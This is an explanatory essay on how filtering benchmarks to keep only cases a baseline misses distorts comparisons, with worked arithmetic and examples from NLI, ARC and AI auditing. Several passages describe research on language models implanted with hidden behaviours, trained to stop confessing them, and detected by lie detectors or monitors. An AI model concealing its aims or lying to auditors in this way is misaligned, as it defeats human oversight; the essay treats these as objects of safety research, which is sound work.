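# Selection effects from filtering safety benchmarks by what simpler methods miss

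## What it means to keep only the cases a baseline misses

Researchers usually compare methods in artificial intelligence on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a recorded correct answer for each and a rule for scoring. Some benchmark builders first remove the cases that a simple method already solves, then report how newer methods do on the rest. This practice is used in several areas of safety research, particularly research that aims to find behaviour a language model does not show openly. There are sensible reasons for it, but it changes what the scores mean.

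Suppose an auditor has a hundred language models, each trained to have one hidden behaviour, such as flattering users, quietly arguing against AI regulation or favouring a particular country. She wants to know whether a new tool that examines a model's internals can find these behaviours. She first asks each model whether it has any unusual habits, and forty of the answers reveal the hidden behaviour. She sets those forty models aside because the tool seems unnecessary for them, runs it on the other sixty, and reports how many it gets right. She also reports how well asking works on the same sixty. Asking scores zero, or close to it if she asks again, because she kept only the models on which it had failed.

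Plain asking is the *baseline* here, the simpler or existing method she compares the new one against. It is also the *filtering model*, the model or method whose successes determine which cases are removed. The hundred models are the *full set*, the forty that confessed are the *discarded set*, and the remaining sixty are the *retained set*.

Using a model to filter a benchmark can bias the comparison for or against that model. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese language models, checks whether the models that helped shape its questions had an advantage when they later took the test. A filter that keeps only a model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage, because the selection itself places it at the bottom.

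A *black-box method* uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Examples include asking the model directly, or writing the first words of its reply and letting it continue. A *white-box method* also reads the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the numbers it computes while it processes a text) or its gradients (which measure how the output would shift if those numbers changed). In work on hidden behaviour, the baseline used as the filter is often a black-box method, because asking questions and reading the answers takes little effort, and the new method being tested is often a white-box one. Readers can then mistake the benchmark's bias against the baseline for evidence that reading internals helps.

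The tasks also differ. In *detection*, a method receives an output and decides whether it has a named property, such as being a lie. *Auditing* is more open-ended because the auditor does not know in advance which behaviour to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models with implanted behaviours, defines auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours.

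Leaving a case out is sometimes just a matter of scope. *Did you lie?* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, excludes one variant of an AuditBench model because it did not lie consistently enough to supply training data. A model that admits its behaviour is not lying about it, so a lie detector has nothing to detect. The auditor's forty models, however, do have the behaviours her tool ought to find, so dropping them removes forty genuine tests of the tool.

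### Three ways of filtering

The auditor runs the filtering model on every case and removes those it solves. Building a test set by removing whatever a chosen model predicts correctly is usually called *adversarial filtering*.

Looser versions of this filtering are common in detection work. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gives a language model a secret instruction, such as to love owls, or to wish the user harm but act helpfully for now. The model then answers everyday questions, and the task is to tell from the answers which instruction it had. The baselines are prompted classifiers, which are language models asked to pick the instruction from a list of candidates. Before the comparison, Amram removes every answer that contains a giveaway word, and then every answer that a judge model finds harmful or distinguishable from an ordinary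 assistant's. The judge, Olmo 3 Instruct, is also one of the baselines, though with a different prompt.

That overlap may do little harm. The judge rejected roughly the same fraction of answers whatever the secret instruction, so it is very unlikely to have been picking out the revealing ones. The word filter removed answers much less evenly. Its list of animal, nature and railway words removed 48% of the owl-loving model's answers and 2% of those from a model with no secret instruction.

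*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies a similar filter to the search for hidden biases. It drops a candidate bias if the model already mentions the factor in its written reasoning, because an influence the model acknowledges is not hidden. The filter removed between 35 and 57% of the candidate concepts for loan approvals, depending on the model, but between 78 and 87% for university admissions.

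A coarser approach is to choose among whole tasks. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues wanted a testbed for tools that analyse a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They gave priority to tasks on which a language model that only reads the reasoning falls short. Selecting whole tasks can keep some items that the baseline gets right, so its score is low but not zero, and the result looks more like an ordinary comparison. To judge that result, a reader would want to know how many candidate tasks there were and how the baseline did on the rejected ones.

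The last way is to build the cases so that the baseline cannot work. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models, once they had a hidden behaviour, often confessed to it when asked. This seemed unrealistic to them as a stand-in for more capable models that might conceal their aims. They did not drop the models that confessed. They trained them further, until confessions became rare. (Other kinds of conversation can still expose a behaviour that shows in ordinary replies, so this closes off one simple method and leaves others open.)

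How well others can check the results later depends largely on how the builder obtained the cases that the baseline misses. If she dropped single items and kept a list of them, other people can run every method on the discarded items and restore the full comparison. If she chose among tasks, they need the rejected tasks, which may never have got past a pilot. If she built cases to defeat the baseline, there is no discarded set, and the nearest substitute would be the same models before the extra training.

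### Why people filter

The most common complaint about old benchmarks is that everything scores near the top. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest anyone has observed on that test. By their measure, nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated. Government AI institutes make much the same point in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, which says that a benchmark that is too easy or too hard does not help to compare models. Dropping the easy cases is a quick way to make room for higher scores. In their workshop paper *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, Ivanova and colleagues say that chain-of-thought monitoring has the same problem, since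 current language models already saturate the existing tests.

Saving money is another motive for shortening benchmarks. Testing an AI agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, takes a full loop of actions for each task, whereas an ordinary question takes one prompt and one answer. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars. A pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark with images, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Each figure covers one run of one configuration. Shorter tests would reduce these costs, but *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) warns that rankings can change with the choice of items.

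*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), by researchers at Meta and two American universities, describes a careful procedure for shrinking multiple-choice benchmarks to reduce the cost of evaluation. Seven open language models from different developers answer every question. If all seven are right, each with a confidence above 0.8, the question counts as easy. The procedure drops all but a random tenth of the easy questions, which it keeps in case future models lose the ability to answer them. Two more filters remove near-duplicates and questions that all seven models can answer from the options alone, a sign that the questions may have been in their training data. On ARC, a set of school science questions, filtering cut 3,530 items to 1,097 and hardly changed the ranking of the models.

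Dropping the questions that all seven models used for filtering answer correctly makes sense for comparing those seven, because such questions do not distinguish between them. The same reasoning does not apply to the auditor's forty models. The baseline solves all forty and the new tool may not, so they are direct evidence of which of the two is better.

Even in the careful version, questions whose recorded answers are wrong may make up a larger share of the shortened test than of the original. Its designers, who point this out, tried to remove such questions but did not succeed. Cases whose recorded answer is wrong or disputed are called *label noise*.

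Builders also filter to remove shortcuts. A *dataset artifact* is a pattern, introduced when a dataset was made, that lets a method find the answer without the skill under test. Ivanova and colleagues describe one in the task of predicting whether a model is about to stop reasoning. Longer stretches of reasoning are more likely to be near their end, so a method can do well by measuring length and ignoring the content. A builder who suspects such an artifact can run a deliberately shallow method and drop whatever it solves. SMART filtering relies on a similar assumption, that leaked or gameable questions are often the easier ones. But filtering also removes items that a shallow method gets right by luck and items that a competent baseline gets right because it has the skill.

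Another motive is interest in what a new method adds. Ivanova and colleagues see little reason to work on a task that has "already been solved by a general method". They allow an exception for tasks that help someone develop a particular tool, even if reading the reasoning would work as well. Amram's filter has a similar purpose, since the study is about signals that remain after everything overt is removed. This motive fits the filter best, because the retained set can measure what a method adds to the baseline.

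### Which question the comparison answers

NAAIMES advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark, because the purpose shapes every later decision. Someone comparing a new method with a baseline may want to know which to use alone, whether to add the new one to the baseline, or which does better on hard cases, and the answers to these questions can differ.

Someone who will run only one method needs to know its *standalone score*, the share of the full set that it solves by itself. The auditor cannot calculate this score for her tool because she never ran it on the models that confessed. The tool might have found all forty behaviours or missed most of them, since a tool that works on secretive models may not work on ones that confess.

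If she already has the baseline and means to keep it, she instead wants the *added coverage*, the share of the full set that the new method solves and the baseline does not. Every success on the retained set is such a case, so her count is right and she only has to divide it by a hundred instead of sixty. To get the benefit of both methods, though, she has to know which one to believe when they disagree. A confession is fairly easy to recognise, but if the two methods return different answers and she can't tell which is right, the pair hasn't solved the case even though one of them has.

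Researchers can also measure a tool's benefit directly as *uplift*, which is how much better the same auditor does with the tool than without it. Sheshadri and colleagues do this with an automated auditor that can always chat with the model and receives one extra tool at a time.

Medicine has long distinguished between using a test alone and adding it to an existing one. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, describe three roles for a new diagnostic test. A replacement is used instead of the existing test, an add-on is used after it, and a triage test is used before it to decide who needs it. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, want researchers to choose the role before the study begins and use it to determine how accurate the test has to be. Their example is a triage test that misses one sick patient in a thousand and clears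 30% of the healthy ones. It can be useful because it spares that 30% any further testing, but a replacement that raised a false alarm for the other 70% would usually be a poor one. They add that a test's accuracy varies with the setting and how the test is used.

The auditor has triaged the models by simply asking them and used her tool as an add-on, which is a reasonable way to get through a hundred models. She makes a mistake only if she then recommends the tool as a replacement for asking.

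The retained cases are hard for the baseline, but not necessarily for other methods. A tool that reads activations may work well on a model that keeps quiet under questioning and poorly on one that confesses at once. To find out which method is best on hard cases, the auditor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any of the methods being compared, such as the time human experts take or how much training against confession each model had. If the baseline's own failures define which cases are hard, its score on those cases reflects *selection bias*, which is error that arises because the way of choosing cases is tied to the result being measured.

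## A constructed example: three detection methods on 1,000 cases

Suppose the auditor now has 1,000 transcripts of conversations, and in each one a language model tells a lie. She runs three lie detectors on them, and a detector solves a case if it flags the lie. Method A, her baseline, flags 700. Method B flags 800, of which A also flags 680 and misses 120. Method C flags only 500, but 180 of those are lies that A misses. (The numbers are imaginary, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

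On the full set, B comes first, A second and C last. The auditor then drops the 700 cases that A solves and compares the methods on the other 300. A scores zero, B solves 120 (40%) and C solves 180 (60%). C has moved from last to first and B's score has halved, although none of the methods has changed.

| Method | Solved among A's 700 | Solved among the other 300 | Standalone score | Score on the retained set | Cases covered together with A |
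|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 700 |
| B | 680 | 120 | 80% | 40% | 820 |
| C | 320 | 180 | 50% | 60% | 880 |

### Why B and C change places

A score on the retained set is a conditional probability, the chance that a method solves a case given that A failed on it. For B it is

P(B solves | A fails) = (P(B) − P(A and B)) / (1 − P(A))

where P(A) and P(B) are the standalone scores and P(A and B) is the share of the full set that both methods solve. The top line counts B's successes minus the ones it shares with A, and the bottom line is the share of cases that A misses. B gets (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.30 = 0.40, and C gets (0.50 − 0.32) / 0.30 = 0.60.

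B and C differ in how much they overlap with A. If B's successes were independent of A's, B would solve 80% of the cases A solves and 80% of the cases A misses, so filtering would not change its score. A and B would then have 560 solved cases in common. They actually have 680 in common, 120 more, so B solves only 120 cases in the retained set instead of 240. C shares 320 solved cases with A, slightly fewer than the 350 expected by chance, so its score goes up.

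The same formula can be rearranged to show the size of the shift:

P(B solves | A fails) = P(B) − (P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)) / (1 − P(A))

The term in the first bracket is the covariance, the overlap beyond what chance would give. Dividing it by A's failure rate magnifies it. When A solves 70% of the cases, each percentage point of extra overlap lowers B's score on the retained set by 3.3 points. If A solved 90%, each would lower it by 10 points.

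This filter penalizes methods that build on the baseline. An improved version of A that solves everything A solves and another 100 cases would have a standalone score of 80%, the same as B's, and there would be no reason to keep using the old A. On the retained set, the improved version would score 33%, the lowest possible for a method with a standalone score of 80%.

A reader also cannot calculate a method's standalone score from its filtered score. C's 60% is compatible with any standalone score between 18% and 88%, and B's 40% with any between 12% and 82%.

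Real methods overlap in the same uneven way. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests AI agents on 200 questions answered using a geochemistry simulator, and records which questions each agent gets right under two ways of reading the simulator's output. GPT-5.4 answered 145 correctly with a structured interface and 140 with the raw output. Keeping only the questions it missed with the structured interface leaves 55, of which it answered 40% correctly with the raw output and, by construction, none with the structured interface. Keeping only those it missed with the raw output leaves 60, of which it answered 45% correctly with the structured interface and none with the raw output.

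The counts for other models show how much the overlap matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 167 questions correctly from the raw output, far more than GPT-5.2's 123. But Sonnet failed on nearly the same questions with the raw output as with the structured interface, so from the raw output it answered only 4 of the 29 questions (14%) it had missed with the interface. GPT-5.2 answered 42 of the 93 (45%) it had missed.

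Rankings of many models can shift too. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on which model did the filtering.

### When the filtered score is the right one

If the auditor will keep running A regardless, C is the better detector to add. A and C together flag 880 of the lies, while A and B flag 820. The filtered scores rank B and C correctly here. C catches 60% of the 30% that A misses, which adds 18% of the full set, while B adds 12%. If she had relied on standalone scores, she would have picked B and caught 60 fewer lies.

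Researchers who write solvers for hard logic problems know this situation well, because they can run several solvers at once and take the first answer. *Evaluating QBF Solvers* (2017) calls the ideal combination the virtual best solver. On each of the paper's benchmark sets, this combination solved 50 to 70% more problems than the best single solver. On one set, RAReQS ranked second but contributed the most to the combination.

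*A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) reports a more extreme case, in which a solver called Yuck ranked low in a 2021 competition but still added a good deal to the group. That finding is based on the Shapley value, which accounts for what a solver adds to every possible group of the others. A filtered score measures only what a method adds to one such group, the baseline by itself.

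That restriction matters if the auditor is free to retire A. Without A, B and C cover at least 860 cases, because B solves 680 of the cases A solves and C solves 180 of the cases A misses. They could cover all 1,000, depending on how their successes overlap. The auditor can't tell from the 40% and 60% figures whether B and C together beat A and C.

### Luck in the baseline's first run

The example so far assumes that each method either always solves a given case or never does. But many detectors are language models, whose output is usually partly random, so the same detector may flag a lie on one run and miss it on the next.

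Suppose A flags each lie with probability 0.9 in the easier half of the transcripts and 0.5 in the harder half. It still flags 700 on average, and a single run misses about 50 lies in the easier half and 250 in the harder half. If the auditor runs A again on those 300, A flags about 45 of the 50 and 125 of the 250, for a total of 170, or 57%. That is well above B's 40% and just below C's rate.

To get the general formula, write p for A's chance of solving a particular case and E for the average over the full set. A case ends up in the retained set with probability 1 − p. The probability that A misses it the first time and solves it the second time is p(1 − p). So A's expected score when it runs again on the retained set is

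E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

In the example this is (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25) / 0.30, or 0.57.

The second run would score 70% if every case had the same p of 0.7, since A's misses would have been due to chance, and zero if every p were either 0 or 1. The example lies between these. The retained cases are harder for A, as five in six come from the harder half, and that accounts for the fall from 70% to 57%. The rest of the fall, from 57% to zero, happens only because the auditor scored A on the same run she used to choose the cases.

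A score picked for being extreme tends to be less extreme when measured again. This is called *regression to the mean*, a name that comes from Galton's work on heredity in the 1880s. *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents, and found that the children's heights were only about two-thirds as far from the average as their parents' heights.

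Psychologists face almost the same problem as the auditor. To show that people can learn or perceive something unconsciously, a researcher may test participants' awareness, keep only those who score at or below chance, and show that they still respond to the stimulus. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, simulated 200 participants whose awareness and performance were weakly correlated, at 0.28. Those with awareness scores of zero or less still averaged 64 on performance, against 101 for the whole group. This could be mistaken for unconscious processing, but some of the low awareness scores were due to measurement error, so the selected participants were not all unaware. Likewise, the auditor's 300 transcripts are not all lies that A is unable to detect.

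The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent programming problems and estimated E[p(1 − p)] for each model. Dividing each estimate by the model's failure rate gives its expected score when it retries the problems it failed. Under the more detailed of their two prompts, this score ranges from about 2% for Qwen-Turbo, which passed 35% of its attempts, to about 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 81%. It is around 30% or higher for all four models that passed more than 80%. Keeping only the problems a model fails may therefore exaggerate its weakness more when the model is strong, at least on tasks like these.

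The effect was also large on the geochemistry questions. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* ran GPT-5.1 four times with the structured interface, and the model's answers to 59% of the questions changed between right and wrong at least once. If one of those runs had been the filter, another run would have solved about 32% of the retained questions on average.

A model's results can vary between runs even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make it always pick the most likely next word. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a coding model at that setting, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail.

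Chance also complicates the case for adding a new method. If A behaves as in the example, running it a second time flags about 170 more lies and brings the total to 870, which is more than the 820 from adding B and nearly as many as from adding C. When a paper reports a new method's successes on cases the baseline missed, a second run of the baseline may have caught some of them too.

Requiring A to fail twice before a case counts as hard has limited benefit. About 130 cases would meet this requirement, nearly all from the harder half, and a third run of A would still solve about 52% of them.

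### Wrong labels

A baseline can also fail a case because the case is mislabelled. Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 transcripts, the model said something false but believed it, and the labeller mistook this for lying. A good detector will usually not flag such a transcript. When it doesn't, the scoring rule counts a failure and the filter keeps the case.

If a baseline somewhat stronger than A flags 90% of the 950 real lies and 5% of the 50 mislabelled transcripts, it misses 95 real lies and, on average, 47.5 mislabelled transcripts. The share of wrong labels therefore rises from 5% in the full set to a third in the retained set.

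Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general rule. If π is the share of wrong labels in the full set, c the share of mislabelled cases that survive the filter, and f the share of all cases that survive it, the share of wrong labels in the retained set is

πc / f

which here is 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.1425, or one third. Nearly all the mislabelled cases survive, so c is already close to 1. What mainly drives the result is f, which shrinks as the baseline improves. For the original A, which leaves 300 cases, the same 47.5 mislabelled ones would make up 16% of the retained set. For a baseline that flags 98% of the real lies they would make up 71%. (In Guo's own measurements on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, wrong labels rose from 11% of all images to 61% of those that 66 classifiers all got wrong.)

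Wrong labels also change what counts as a good score. If a third of the retained transcripts are wrongly labelled as lies, a perfect lie detector scores 67%, while a detector that flags every transcript scores 100%.

### False alarms

That last detector would look much worse if the test included honest transcripts. We can see how filtering affects false alarms by returning to the original example, with correct labels, and adding 1,000 transcripts in which nobody lies. If B wrongly flags 5% of these, it raises 50 false alarms. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is then 800 out of 850, or 94%.

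Now the auditor filters the lies as before but keeps all the honest transcripts. B flags 120 of the remaining lies and the same 50 honest transcripts, so its precision is 120 out of 170, or 71%. B and its false-alarm rate have not changed.

Part of the drop in B's precision comes from the smaller share of lies, which falls from half of the test to 23% after filtering. Even if B still caught 80% of the lies, its precision would fall to 83%. The rest of the drop comes from B catching only 40% of the lies that A missed. If C has the same false-alarm rate as B, its precision falls from 91% to 78%, and C overtakes B on this measure too.

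If lies are as common as in this example, B should have a precision of 94% when run alone. If A runs first and passes only the unflagged transcripts to B, B's precision should be 71%, provided that A raises no false alarms.

B's precision also depends heavily on what the auditor does with the honest transcripts. Suppose A has 50 false alarms of its own, and she drops every honest transcript that A correctly leaves unflagged, so only those 50 remain. If B's false alarms are unrelated to A's, B flags two or three of the 50 and its precision rises to about 98%. If B has exactly the same false alarms as A, it flags all 50 and its precision is 71% again. Filtering can therefore raise or lower precision, and a paper that reports precision on a filtered set should state how it treated the honest transcripts.

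### Filters that combine two baselines

A filter that uses more than one baseline can create a relation between methods that does not exist on the full set. Suppose the auditor has a second baseline, D, which flags 600 of the 1,000 lies. Its successes are unrelated to A's, since it flags 60% of the lies that A flags (420 of 700) and 60% of those that A misses (180 of 300). She decides that a lie is too easy if both baselines flag it, so she drops those 420 and keeps 580.

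In the retained set, A solves 280 cases and D solves none of them, because she dropped every case that both had solved. Of the 300 cases that A misses, D solves 60%. Together, A and D cover more cases than either does alone, but no more than any two unrelated detectors with the same scores would. Anyone who saw only the retained set would wrongly conclude that they have opposite strengths and make an unusually good pair.

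This is Berkson's paradox. Choosing cases by a rule that depends on two variables can make the variables look related when they are not, or hide a real relation. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) is the original source, and concerns the risks of studying diseases only in hospital patients.

Downey works through a simplified version of Berkson's example in *Jumping to Conclusions*. In an imaginary population, 3% of people have an inflamed gall bladder, whether or not they have diabetes, and either illness makes a person more likely to be in hospital. Among the hospital's patients, about 6% of those with diabetes have the inflammation, compared with 13% of those without diabetes. Patients without diabetes must be there for some other reason, which for many of them is their gall bladder.

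The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a 1970s survey in which respiratory disease and diseases affecting movement were unrelated in the general population. Among people who had recently been in hospital, the odds of having one were about four times as high for those who had the other, because people with both were more likely to be admitted.

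Filters that add up the baselines' scores carry the same risk. Downey gives a parallel from university admissions, based on about 1,400 Americans who took the SAT, a college entrance test. Their verbal and maths scores had a correlation of 0.73, but among the 95 whose combined score was at least 1,320, the correlation was −0.33. A builder who adds two detectors' confidence scores and keeps the transcripts with the lowest totals makes a similar selection, but of low totals instead of high ones.

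SMART filtering also drops questions because several models all answer them correctly, so its shortened tests will tend to understate those models' accuracy.

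## Inference and science questions that shallow methods could answer

Some of the best-known filtered test sets date from 2018, when researchers found that very simple programs could pass tests of language understanding without doing what the tests were meant to require. The filter for one of these sets was unusually well justified because it used a deliberately handicapped model that nobody would want to use for anything else.

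### Guessing from half the question

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might or might not be true.

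The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset has about 550,000 such pairs. Online workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. MultiNLI, a successor, added premises from other sources, such as fiction, letters and telephone calls.

A hypothesis alone should not reveal the pair's label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It correctly labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs and between 52 and 54% of MultiNLI's, whereas always choosing the most common label would get 34% and 35% respectively. Such a classifier is called a *hypothesis-only baseline*, which is one type of *partial-input baseline*, a model that sees only part of each case.

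Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural model on ten inference datasets, showing it only the hypothesis from each sentence pair. It scored 69% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one dataset it scored 87%, while the best published model that saw both sentences scored 81%.

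The workers' habits explain much of this. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there, or that the person in the photo is asleep. In the word counts by Poliak and colleagues, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Workers often made neutral hypotheses by adding a detail or a reason, so "tall" and "because" were signs of a neutral hypothesis. They wrote entailed hypotheses with general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues point out that both of these words appear in the example that SNLI's instructions gave the workers. Length was also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

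These are dataset artifacts in the sense defined earlier. Someone checking the pairs one by one would not notice them, because each pair is good on its own and the pattern only shows up across thousands of pairs.

### The pairs that the classifier missed

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into an Easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a Hard part, which it got wrong. They tested three leading models of the time on both. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. The weakest, DAM, scored 84.7%, 92.4% and 69.4%. The three models ranked in the same order throughout, but the gap between DIIN and DAM grew from 1.8 points on the full set to 3.3 on the Hard part.

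The researchers used the filter carefully. They reported the full scores next to the filtered ones and asked others to use the Hard sets in addition to the original benchmarks. The classifier's score of zero on the Hard part is not misleading, because the classifier was never a candidate for solving the task.

They conclude from the drop that the models rely heavily on artifacts. That may well be true, but the drop only shows that the models and the classifier succeed on the same pairs more often than chance would predict. This would also happen if the Easy pairs were easier for a reader who has both sentences, or if more of the Hard pairs had disputed labels.

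A more direct test is to change the clue but not the correct answer and see whether the model's answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) traces this approach in language inference to work by Srikanth and Rudinger in 2022. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, apply it to a newer task, in which a judge model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and picks the step that went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's builders had inserted the errors, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

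Xu and Gao removed the clue by filling in the missing reasoning after the error. Judges trained on the dataset's own labels lost between 31 and 99 points, while judges without that training lost at most 9. A dataset can therefore contain a clue that only some models use, and training on the dataset seems to make the difference. Gururangan and colleagues' suspicion was reasonable, because the three models they tested had all trained on data with the same artifacts as the test set.

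### Science questions that two simple solvers missed

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) is the set of school science questions that SMART filtering later shortened. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 multiple-choice questions from exams for children aged roughly 8 to 13. They worried that simple algorithms would dominate the scores on such exams and that researchers would keep making small improvements to those algorithms. So they ran two simple solvers and put the 2,590 questions that both missed into a Challenge Set. The 5,197 questions that at least one solver got right became the Easy Set.

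The retrieval solver searches a large collection of web text for sentences that match the question and an option, and picks the option with the best match. The co-occurrence solver picks the option whose words appear unusually often near the question's words. Both can answer that a barometer measures air pressure, since many web pages mention the two together, but they fail on a question about which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" occurs more often with wrong options such as "hardness".

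The table shows the scores of these two solvers and some of the others that Clark and colleagues tested. The last column averages the scores on the two parts, weighted by their number of test questions (1,172 and 2,376).

| Solver | Challenge Set | Easy Set | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence (used as filter) | 2.0% | 77.8% | 52.8% |
| Retrieval (used as filter) | 1.0% | 74.5% | 50.2% |
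| Retrieval with a different text collection | 20.3% | 62.6% | 48.6% |
| DGEM, a neural model | 27.1% | 59.0% | 48.4% |
| BiDAF, a neural model | 26.5% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| TableILP, which reasons over tables of facts | 27.0% | 36.2% | 33.1% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The two solvers used for filtering score highest on the full set of test questions but lowest on the Challenge Set, where they fall far below random guessing and stay above zero only because of partial credit for ties. Anyone who read these scores as ordinary baselines would conclude that the best solver on the full test was worse than guessing. Clark and colleagues put the scores in brackets and note that these solvers defined the dataset. The Easy Set scores are no better as baselines, because a question could enter that set only if one of the two solvers had answered it correctly.

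The third row shows how much of the near-zero score comes from the selection. It uses the same retrieval method to search a different collection of text, and the Challenge score rises from 1% to 20%. That is still below what guessing would score, probably because some of the same tempting wrong answers appear in both collections.

Clark and colleagues also report that none of their solvers did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set, which they take as a sign of its difficulty. But they acknowledge that nearly all of the other solvers start by retrieving sentences much as the filter does. These solvers fail in some of the same ways as the filter, so their low scores partly reflect that overlap. TableILP, which doesn't retrieve sentences, scores only 9 points lower on the Challenge Set than on the Easy Set, although it does poorly on both.

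ARC's Challenge and Easy sets are similar in grade level, the one measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the solvers. Questions for 8th grade make up 41% of each set, and the shares for other grades are nearly as close. One Challenge question, "Which element makes up most of the air we breathe?", requires only recall. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) found that the text collection released with ARC often contains enough to answer a question even when a simple search returns irrelevant sentences. A solver's failure on such questions may be due more to its search than to the reasoning required.

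### What a baseline's failure leaves open

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, argue that a shallow model's failure to solve a case does little to rule out a shortcut. The failure shows only that the model did not find a pattern in the part of the case that it saw.

One deliberately absurd dataset contains three copies of every SNLI pair, each with a different label, and replaces each premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance because each hypothesis appears once with each label, but a model that is also given the premise can get the answer directly from it.

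A premise-only baseline would detect that trick, so Feng and colleagues made a second dataset with a code word in each sentence. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and E with B means neutral. Neither word predicts the label on its own, so both partial-input baselines fail, but a model that sees the whole pair can still score 100% without understanding anything.

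They then looked for the same problem in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, scored 70.1%. When they added one word from the premise, its last noun, the score rose to 74.6%. The extra 4.5 points are 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had missed, which are the ones that would count as hard. (A retrained classifier will always solve some pairs that an earlier one missed, but normally it would lose about as many as it gained.)

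In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the classifier is given only one other word, "camera". It correctly answers "contradiction". The word "camera" doesn't imply that the boy isn't crying, but in similar training pairs the children were smiling at a camera.

A single extra word revealed shortcuts in 15% of the hard pairs. Others may also have shortcuts, but the experiment doesn't show that most do. The full-input classifier scored 88.3%, and it is unknown how much of its remaining advantage comes from understanding the premise.

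### Flaws and valid easy cases

Whether a filter improves a test depends on how the filtering model got its answers. If it labelled a pair as a contradiction because the hypothesis contained "Nobody", its success is not evidence of inference, and there is a good case for not counting it. But a child answers the barometer question by remembering that barometers measure air pressure, and the retrieval solver looks up the same fact, so dropping that question makes the test harder without making it more valid.

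Some of the successes that Poliak and colleagues found relied on real knowledge about the world but bypassed the comparison of two sentences that the datasets were supposed to test. In one dataset, without seeing the premise, their model judged that "experts" were sentient in some event and that "the campaign" was not.

Multiple-choice filters also remove some questions by chance. If two solvers pick independently and at random from four options, at least one will be right 44% of the time. Real solvers don't choose quite like that, but some questions must be in ARC's Easy set because a solver picked the right answer by chance.

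Even when the flaw is real, deleting the affected cases may not repair it. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of dropping every contradiction that contains the word "no". In the remaining data, "no" appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue to those labels. The filter would also discard pairs that depend on knowing that a dog is an animal, which is an inference a model ought to learn. They would rather balance the giveaway words across the labels or change the instructions to the workers. Filtering would not work for the agent logs where the reasoning stopped after the error, because the simple rule solves all but one of the 311.

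Another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined shows why it helps to look for the flaw directly. GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that reads one turn at a time each locate 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 are the same. Removing the failures that one method locates leaves 81, on which that method scores zero and the other scores 57%.

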